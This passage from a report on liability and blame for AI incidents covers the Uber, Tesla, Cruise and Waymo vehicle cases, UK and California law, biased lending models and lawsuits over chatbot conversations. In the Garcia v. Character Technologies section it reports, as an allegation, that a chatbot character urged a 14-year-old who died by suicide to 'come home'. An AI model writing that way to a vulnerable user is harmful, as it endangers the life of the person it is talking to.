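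A camera in each car filmed the driver, so Uber could have checked whether its drivers were paying attention, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after someone reported a problem, they sometimes saw drivers using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

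Five days before Herzberg died, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that some backup drivers lacked proper training. He also recommended going back to two people per car (The Verge Today, 2018).

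### Payment, explanation, repair and prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days. Vanian (2018) noted in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that the settlement spared the company a court ruling on who is liable when an automated car crashes. The terms are secret. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber settles self-driving car crash case with victim's family*, said he respected the family's privacy but wished the terms were public.

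The settlement did not produce a public explanation. A year later, Walker Smith still wanted Uber to "publicly apologize and explain what specifically went wrong" (Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*). The NTSB gave the fullest explanation in November 2019, using data Uber supplied. The NTSB investigates without assigning blame, so it described Uber's decisions in detail but did not ask anyone at Uber to justify them to the family.

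Uber did much better at repair. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited the cars to 25 mph, put two people in each and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The city of Tempe also removed a decorative brick path in the central reservation that had looked like a place to cross, and put rocks there instead. Arizona did less, and the NTSB found that the state still had no process for checking a company's safety plans before allowing it to test.

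In March 2019 a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). In her one-page letter she gave no reasons and didn't discuss individual managers. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez, with negligent homicide, in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

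### Whether the safety driver deserved the most blame

Vasquez deserved blame. Her account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip, although Uber banned phones and had trained her to watch for people crossing mid-block. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died.

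The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The safety driver therefore didn't need to respond instantly, though *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to do so.

Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. She had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. If the lawyers were right, Uber's working practices may have contributed to her distraction, but she would still have been looking away from the road for five seconds at more than 40 mph.

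The case against Uber's managers is at least as strong. They removed the second operator and disabled the car's built-in automatic emergency braking, which left one person to catch the software's mistakes. They seldom checked whether that person was watching the road, although they knew that some drivers used phones. Their decisions affected every trip the fleet made, while Vasquez's lapse endangered people on one route for one evening. The managers also had months to reconsider.

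The public evidence doesn't settle how much any particular manager understood, and no court has examined the question. Robbie Miller's email shows that seven people received a warning, but the five days between the email and the crash are too few to conclude that they had decided to ignore it. A manager who had heard similar warnings for months would have been reckless, while one who sincerely believed that the tablet had made the second person unnecessary might have been only negligent.

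The NTSB's wording may have made Vasquez look guiltier than the evidence justifies. It named her failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, but the person whose failure was the main cause of a death is not necessarily the person most to blame for it. Vasquez is only partly an example of the moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death. Still, she was the only person convicted, although she had the least power over how Uber tested its cars, and there is no good reason to think she deserved more blame than everyone above her.

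### Benavides v. Tesla

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could divide fault between a driver and a company, something the Arizona courts never had to do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

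In August 2025 the jurors found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. Tesla's 33% share came to about $19.5 million for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

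So Tesla, the party with the smaller share of the fault, received the punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that this was a mistake because the jury blamed mainly the driver and Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

The first half of that argument is weak, because the percentages compare two parties' fault for one crash, while punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. Suppose a factory manager removes the guard from a saw to speed up production, and a worker loses a finger when he reaches across the blade while looking at his phone. A jury could reasonably find the worker mostly responsible for his injury and still think that only the manager deserves punishment, for knowingly endangering everyone who used the saw.

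Under Florida law, punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which roughly means conscious disregard for other people's safety. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla misled drivers by calling the system Autopilot and released it before it was ready. Tesla replied that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system's speed control. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, Tesla also said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". That is a good objection to making Tesla pay for every careless driver, but it doesn't answer the claim that Tesla encouraged the carelessness.

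Tesla also gave a poor account of its part in the crash. The victims' lawyers accused it of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the impact, which their expert later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. If that is true, nobody deserves blame for deceiving the family, but the family still had to hire an expert to get an explanation that Tesla could have given them.

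In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set aside the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.

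Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general also supports the appeal, as do the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. They want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive award by more than a third, but a limit based on the victims' full losses would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce the award.

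Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the Tesla's driver, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Such settlements pay victims sooner and spare them a trial, but the public doesn't see the evidence on whether Tesla deserved blame.

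### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, paid its victim and repaired its cars, but it did not answer regulators honestly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

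The driver who fled deserves most of the blame for the initial collision. Cruise's engineers had built a car that could drive off with someone underneath it, when an attentive human driver would have stayed put. That was a serious design fault, but the sequence of events was unusual, and the fault alone doesn't show that any engineer was careless.

Cruise's employees met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that employees had tried to play the whole video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it instead of describing what happened. More than 100 people at Cruise already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it in the meetings. Cruise also left it out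 of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and passenger services in driverless cars
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
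- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to certain conditions

These come to about $2.1 million. News reports put the company's settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million, so Cruise paid several times more for the injury than for misleading the authorities. In terms of desert, the order should be reversed. The injury came mostly from another driver's crime and a fault that Cruise may not have foreseen, but its employees knew about the dragging and could simply have told the regulators. (The suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.)

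It is less clear how much blame any one employee deserves. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. Some of the 100 employees probably assumed that a colleague had already disclosed the dragging. That is a fair excuse for an engineer who never spoke to a regulator, but a poor one for the people in the meetings, who could see that nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, but prosecutors charged no individual.

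### Waymo and the safer fleet

Waymo, Cruise's former rival, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

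If nobody was hurt, the freeway episodes were near misses and not AI incidents as this report uses the term. California could restrict the cars because they were dangerous, without waiting for an injury or deciding that anyone at Waymo deserved blame.

Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. That is a large difference over a long distance, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on whether the human drivers it chose are comparable. The overall average is also weak evidence about safety on freeways, where the cars have driven less, and about deaths. Roughly 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one would expect human drivers to have only three or four deaths over this distance,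 too few for a precise comparison.

If the 82% reduction is right, human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes where Waymo had 18. In that case nobody deserves blame merely for putting the cars on the road, because the alternative was worse, as in the earlier example of the fleet that killed three people instead of nine.

But a good average safety record doesn't excuse every decision about the fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district said this had continued after an update meant to stop it. If someone at a robotaxi company knows that the cars pass school buses illegally and could keep them away from schools until engineers fix the problem, but doesn't, the cars' safety elsewhere is no defence, just as an excellent record is no defence for a surgeon who operates drunk.

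The average doesn't reduce what the company owes the people it injures, either. The victims of the 18 crashes have the same medical bills as anyone else, and some of them might not have been hurt if people had been driving. They can also reasonably ask what went wrong. Preventing 82 crashes is a very good reason to run robotaxis, but it doesn't explain why one of them hit a particular cyclist.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

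The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns these duties before a crash happens. It applies to vehicles the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally. The safety principles for authorisation must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

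The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If it runs a red light, the user has committed no offence. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. Users also keep duties that don't involve driving, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

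Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can demand information from the entity, fine it, order it to change its systems or suspend the authorisation. It can also order the entity to put right harm or inconvenience a vehicle has caused others, which is close to making remedial responsibility a legal duty. Separate inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame.

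Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate anyone the car injures while driving itself, even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove that the software was defective, which is expensive under the usual legal tests.

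Punishment is reserved mainly for dishonesty. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it should have given, and the crime is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors can also charge the manager the company nominated to answer for that information. These offences are aimed at conduct like Cruise's report about the dragging.

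The immunity would probably not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was an unfinished test vehicle that needed a person to watch it, and Autopilot only assists a driver, so neither would have qualified for authorisation. The Act does address one complaint against Tesla by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself.

Under the Act, some deaths will also lead to no punishment. If an authorised car kills a child even though its maker was honest and careful and its user did nothing wrong, the family will receive compensation and should get an explanation, but probably no one will be convicted. This would be a real case of Danaher's retribution gap. Leaving the death unpunished is reasonable, because the alternative is to convict someone who doesn't deserve it. No one yet knows whether the public will accept this. In 2025 the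 government said it expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

### Traffic notices for companies in California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

A state law known as AB 1777 changed this in July 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to investigate the company or to restrict or suspend its permit.

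A record of the U-turn is more useful than a fine, though it may seem unfair that a human driver would have to pay for the same turn. A few hundred dollars would mean nothing to a company of Waymo's size, and nobody in the car chose to make the turn. Thousands of cars run the same software, so if police in five cities report the same U-turn, the company probably has one fault to repair, and the DMV can ask why it hasn't done so. A manager who has read all five notices and leaves the software unchanged can no longer claim that nobody knew about the problem.

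## Automated lending decisions

When a lender's software treats a group of people unfairly, the harm may be spread over thousands of refusals and several years. Unlike someone injured in a crash, a person refused a loan may not know that she has been harmed. She can't see how the software treated other applicants, and she may assume, perhaps correctly, that her credit record was too weak. The unfairness may appear only when someone compares the results for large groups, and usually only the lender has the applications.

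A lender may not know whether its automated system is refusing people wrongly or treating groups unequally. It sees when a borrower defaults, but it never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who tests for unequal results usually has to estimate both from names and addresses.

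### A model that never sees race or sex

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law from the 1970s, forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex. A model that ignores both can still approve two groups at very different rates, for example if it relies heavily on how long applicants have had credit in their own names.

| Credit history | Approval rate | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
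|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 90% | 600 | 540 | 300 | 270 |
| Less than ten years | 40% | 400 | 160 | 700 | 280 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

Two people with equally long histories have the same chance of a loan, whichever group they belong to. Group B does worse overall because fewer of its members have long histories. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule has worse results for a protected group. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

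The four-fifths ratio is a rough test for disparate impact that American regulators adopted for hiring in 1978 and analysts later borrowed for lending. It is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, and a result below 0.8 is a warning. Here, 55% divided by 70% is 0.79, so the model narrowly fails. The ratio can miss large differences in refusal rates. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 80% of group B would pass with 0.82, although it refused group B ten times as often.

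Failing the test doesn't prove that the model is unfair, since people with long histories may really be more likely to repay. But a credit record can mislead. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives the example of payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. These lenders don't usually tell credit agencies when a customer repays, but unpaid loans often end up on credit reports.

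Suppose that also checking whether applicants had paid their rent on time would let the lender approve another 40 people from group A and 100 from group B without a higher default rate. The approval rates would rise to 74% and 65%, and the ratio to 0.88. Under the traditional legal test, a lender could defend a rule with a disparate impact if the rule met a real business need and no less discriminatory rule would have met it equally well, so a lender that knew about the rent data and ignored it would have a poor defence.

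### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. The bank decided who could have one and how much they could borrow. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported that he too had received a much better offer than his wife. Within days the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

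The Department, which regulates banks in New York, examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of an unlawful disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as debts, income and missed payments. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but often only one of them was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

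This is good evidence that the bank didn't treat women worse than men with similar records. It is weaker evidence about the kind of gap in the table, because comparing people with equally long histories would find no difference there either. The Department didn't publish overall approval rates for women and men, and it warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. For instance, if a wife helps to pay a mortgage in her husband's name, her payments may not count towards her credit score. Extra data doesn't always solve such problems. Goldman Sachs let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of Apple purchases, but dropped the scheme after concluding that it didn't make decisions more accurate.

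The Department was more critical of how the bank dealt with its customers. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals but not credit limits, so a woman with a twentieth of her husband's limit had no right to an explanation. The bank also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the publicity. It had an answer to the complaints all along, and might have avoided much of the anger by giving it to customers before a regulator asked.

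Apple and Goldman Sachs later paid penalties over the card, but not for bias. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that Goldman Sachs had mishandled transaction disputes and misled customers about interest-free instalments. It ordered the bank to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple had to pay $25 million for failing to pass disputes on to the bank and for its part in the instalment scheme. The CFPB's *Apple Inc* records that the regulator ended the order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple paid.

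Goldman Sachs's board heard on 16 August 2019 that the disputes system for the Apple Card was "not fully ready", and the card went on sale four days later. Anyone who approved the launch knowing this is a better candidate for blame than the people who built the credit model.

### Earnest and the college default rate

Massachusetts brought a stronger case about a lending model against Earnest, a student loan company. They settled in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The details come from the office's settlement with the company, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*.

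Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans took account of the average default rate at each applicant's college. A nurse who had never missed a payment could therefore get a worse score because other people from her college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. She also alleged that:

- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.
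- Until 2018, staff could overrule the refinancing model without a written policy on when to do so, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.
- Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions.
- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused non-citizens who didn't have a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

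It is hard to find anyone here who deserves blame for prejudice. The Department's report mentions a clearer case from 2012, when Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation showed that the bank had steered Black and Latino borrowers into expensive subprime mortgages while offering better ones to similarly qualified white borrowers. An employee who knowingly does that to a customer because of her race deserves blame. The allegations against Earnest don't describe anyone who chose the college default rate in order to exclude Black applicants. The lack of such a person may help explain why algorithmic discrimination caused less outrage in most experiments.

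People can also deserve blame for carelessness, even if they had no prejudice. Earnest's own policy required its compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received any. If the officer noticed this and did nothing, or if managers knew that nobody was testing the models, they deserve some blame for the results. The settlement doesn't show what any of them knew.

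Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. It also had to stop using college default rates and school rankings, drop the green card rule, test its models for unfair results every year, and appoint a team to oversee them. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias to that team without repercussions.

### American refusal notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons. Lenders usually do this in an "adverse action notice", often by choosing from a standard list of reason codes such as "insufficient length of credit history".

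When Earnest's employees refused an application by hand, they picked up to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some of the factors that the models used, including the college default rate. The Attorney General alleged that employees picked a different reason when the real one wasn't on the menu. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

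The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. The CFPB told lenders that they couldn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying that their models were too complicated to explain. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty itself remained in force, and Massachusetts relied on it in the Earnest settlement two months later. The settlement requires Earnest to use models whose decisions people can interpret and to check that the reasons in its notices are accurate.

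### Whether reason codes explain much

An applicant may not learn much from a reason code, even an accurate one. The official commentary on the American rules allows lenders to choose the main reasons by more than one method, and different methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant scores 50 points for her credit history and 60 for her card balances. All applicants average 75 and 70, while those who only just pass average 55 and 80. Her biggest shortfall is in credit history (25 points) if she is compared with all applicants, but in card balances (20 points) if she is compared with those who only just pass. She might conclude from the first reason that she should wait a few years, and from the second that she should pay off her cards.

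A notice that lists both reasons is better, but it still doesn't say how much she would have to pay off. It also can't reveal a disparate impact. In the earlier example, the model refuses 420 people in group B who have short credit histories. The lender could send each of them a notice truthfully giving that reason, and none of them would learn that their group does worse or that rent records would have helped.

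These are good reasons to improve the notices rather than abolish them. A person who reads that she missed a payment in March can reply that she didn't. This matters because credit records contain many mistakes. The Department cites a 2013 federal report that found that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

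European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled twice on how that right applies to credit scores. One ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, C-634/21), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the exact factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

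If the Court had accepted that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to give the loan applicant a proper explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

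The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, therefore prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human step in and to challenge the result. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

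The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she needed something short and clear enough to use in challenging the decision. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might say, for example, that an applicant would have passed if her income had been €150 a month higher. This is more useful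 than most reason codes, because the applicant can check the figure and knows what would have made a difference.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see. This is a sensible compromise, but it can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the ruling.

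From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that build or use credit-scoring systems. For example, developers will have to examine their training data for possible bias and keep records. These checks and records could reveal differences between groups that no explanation of an individual decision would show.

### American disparate-impact rules in late 2026

For decades, the US regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allowed claims against lenders over unjustified disparate impacts, even if the lenders hadn't intended to discriminate. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed such claims from the regulation, on the grounds that ECOA bans only intentional discrimination. The rule has been in force since 21 July 2026.

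The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

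Disparate-impact claims remain possible for housing loans under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has interpreted that law to allow them. States can also use their own laws. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the college default rate was an unfair business practice under state law and also violated ECOA. The ECOA claim would be harder to make today.

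The new rule brings federal liability for credit discrimination closer to blame, because both now depend on what someone intended. That is a mistake if the purpose of liability is to prevent or compensate for harm. A lender that chose a variable to exclude Black applicants would still break the law, but a lender that never checked the effects of its model now faces much less risk of liability under ECOA. The old test already allowed a practice that produced differences between groups if it met a real business need and the lender had no better way to avoid those differences. This weakens the argument, which supporters of the rule can make, that lenders shouldn't have to justify every statistical difference.

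### Proving a loss

An individual who sues for compensation must also prove that fair treatment would have got her the loan. In the earlier example, the model refuses 450 people in group B, but it would have refused only 300 if it had approved group B at the same rate as group A. Even if a court accepted that comparison, nobody could say which 150 people should have got loans. Each of the 450 would have a one-in-three chance of being among them, so none could show that she had probably lost a loan because of the model.

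If each of the 150 had to keep paying 9% interest on a $30,000 debt instead of refinancing it at 6%, each would lose about $900 a year, which may be too little to justify a lawsuit. Proportional liability would give all 450 people $300 a year each. The lender would pay the right total, but 300 people would receive money for a loss they didn't suffer, and the other 150 would get a third of their losses. ECOA also allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual's case, but only someone who suspects discrimination will sue. The EU's new product liability directive doesn't cover discrimination.

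A public authority can avoid much of this difficulty. The Massachusetts settlement didn't depend on identifying each person Earnest should have approved. But the $2.5 million went to the state, and the Attorney General could choose whether to give any of it to borrowers.

### Reopening past refusals

A lender can often find the people it should have approved, even if a court can't. In the example, it could run its old applications through the version of the model that uses rent records and identify the 100 people in group B and the 40 in group A who would have passed. It could then write to them and offer a new decision without anyone first having to prove prejudice or negligence.

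The Earnest settlement makes this kind of repair possible but doesn't expressly require it. Earnest must keep a record of each decision for four years, and its policies must cover the data it used, the model's prediction and whether it approved the loan. Earnest could use those records to reconsider refusals that turn out to be unfair. But the required changes mostly affect future applicants. An applicant who lost points in 2016 because of her college would benefit only if she applied again or the Attorney General gave her part of the payment.

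In 2019, before anyone had investigated, Goldman Sachs reopened two Apple Card decisions for women whose husbands had large audiences on Twitter. The New York Department of Financial Services later found no unlawful discrimination, so a lender can reconsider a decision without admitting a wrong. In 2020 the bank and Apple started a programme that tells some refused applicants how to qualify, for instance by paying off debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. This helps people whom the bank was right to refuse, but someone refused because of a faulty model needs the bank to correct its mistake.

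Reconsidering an application can't fully make up for the original refusal. Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a fair remedy might include the extra interest they paid. Others will have lost their jobs since, and a new loan could harm them. The lender also has to check any later model trained on the old refusals. If Earnest's later model reproduced the company's earlier decisions, as Massachusetts alleged, correcting those decisions alone would not protect later applicants.

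## Harm from chatbot conversations

A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, which may show exactly what the chatbot wrote before someone died, whereas a refused borrower may never find out how a lender's model assessed her. Deaths that follow chatbot conversations are the hardest test for the claim that people seldom deserve blame for AI incidents. In several American lawsuits, families allege that companies knew their chatbots were dangerous and released them anyway. If that is true, and the companies had no good reason to take the risk, the people who decided to release the chatbots were at least reckless, even though they couldn't predict what a chatbot would write to any one person.

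So far, these are allegations. Early in an American lawsuit, a company can ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the family's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a claim. Findings of fact come later, after both sides have presented evidence. No court has found, in the rulings described here, that a chatbot caused a death or that anyone knew it would.

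### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with fictional characters. He mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the chats were romantic or sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a few months. He left his basketball team and spent more time alone, and a therapist who didn't know about the app thought social media was the problem. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character he said he loved urged him to "come home" to her.

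Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). According to that account, the founders had developed an earlier language model at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left, and their new company launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia also alleges that the app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024, the month Google licensed the technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

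In that May 2025 ruling, Conway let most of the claims proceed, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. The company argued that it had no duty to prevent Sewell's suicide because it never had custody of him, as a hospital has of a patient. Conway held that the company did have a duty, because by releasing the app it had created a foreseeable risk it could control.

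The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It came closest to blame because it requires outrageous conduct that is reckless or intentional, but it failed for reasons that had little to do with what anyone knew. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother wasn't present.

Conway's discussion of Google is more relevant to desert. A company is liable for helping another commit a wrong only if it actually knew of the wrong; ignoring warning signs is not enough. Conway held that if Garcia correctly described Google's internal research on the dangers of its models, that research could support the inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Blame requires only rough foresight. Knowing that users may read too much into a chatbot's words falls short of knowing that a child may die,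 but engineers whose employer had thought their chatbot unsafe to release had more warning than most.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". She quoted Shazeer's remark that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remark is good evidence that he was in a hurry, but not that he knew of a danger to children. Internal emails and test results might have resolved the question at a trial, but the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on confidential terms. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, lists the settlement among several signs that chatbot companies have fewer legal defences than they thought.

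### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

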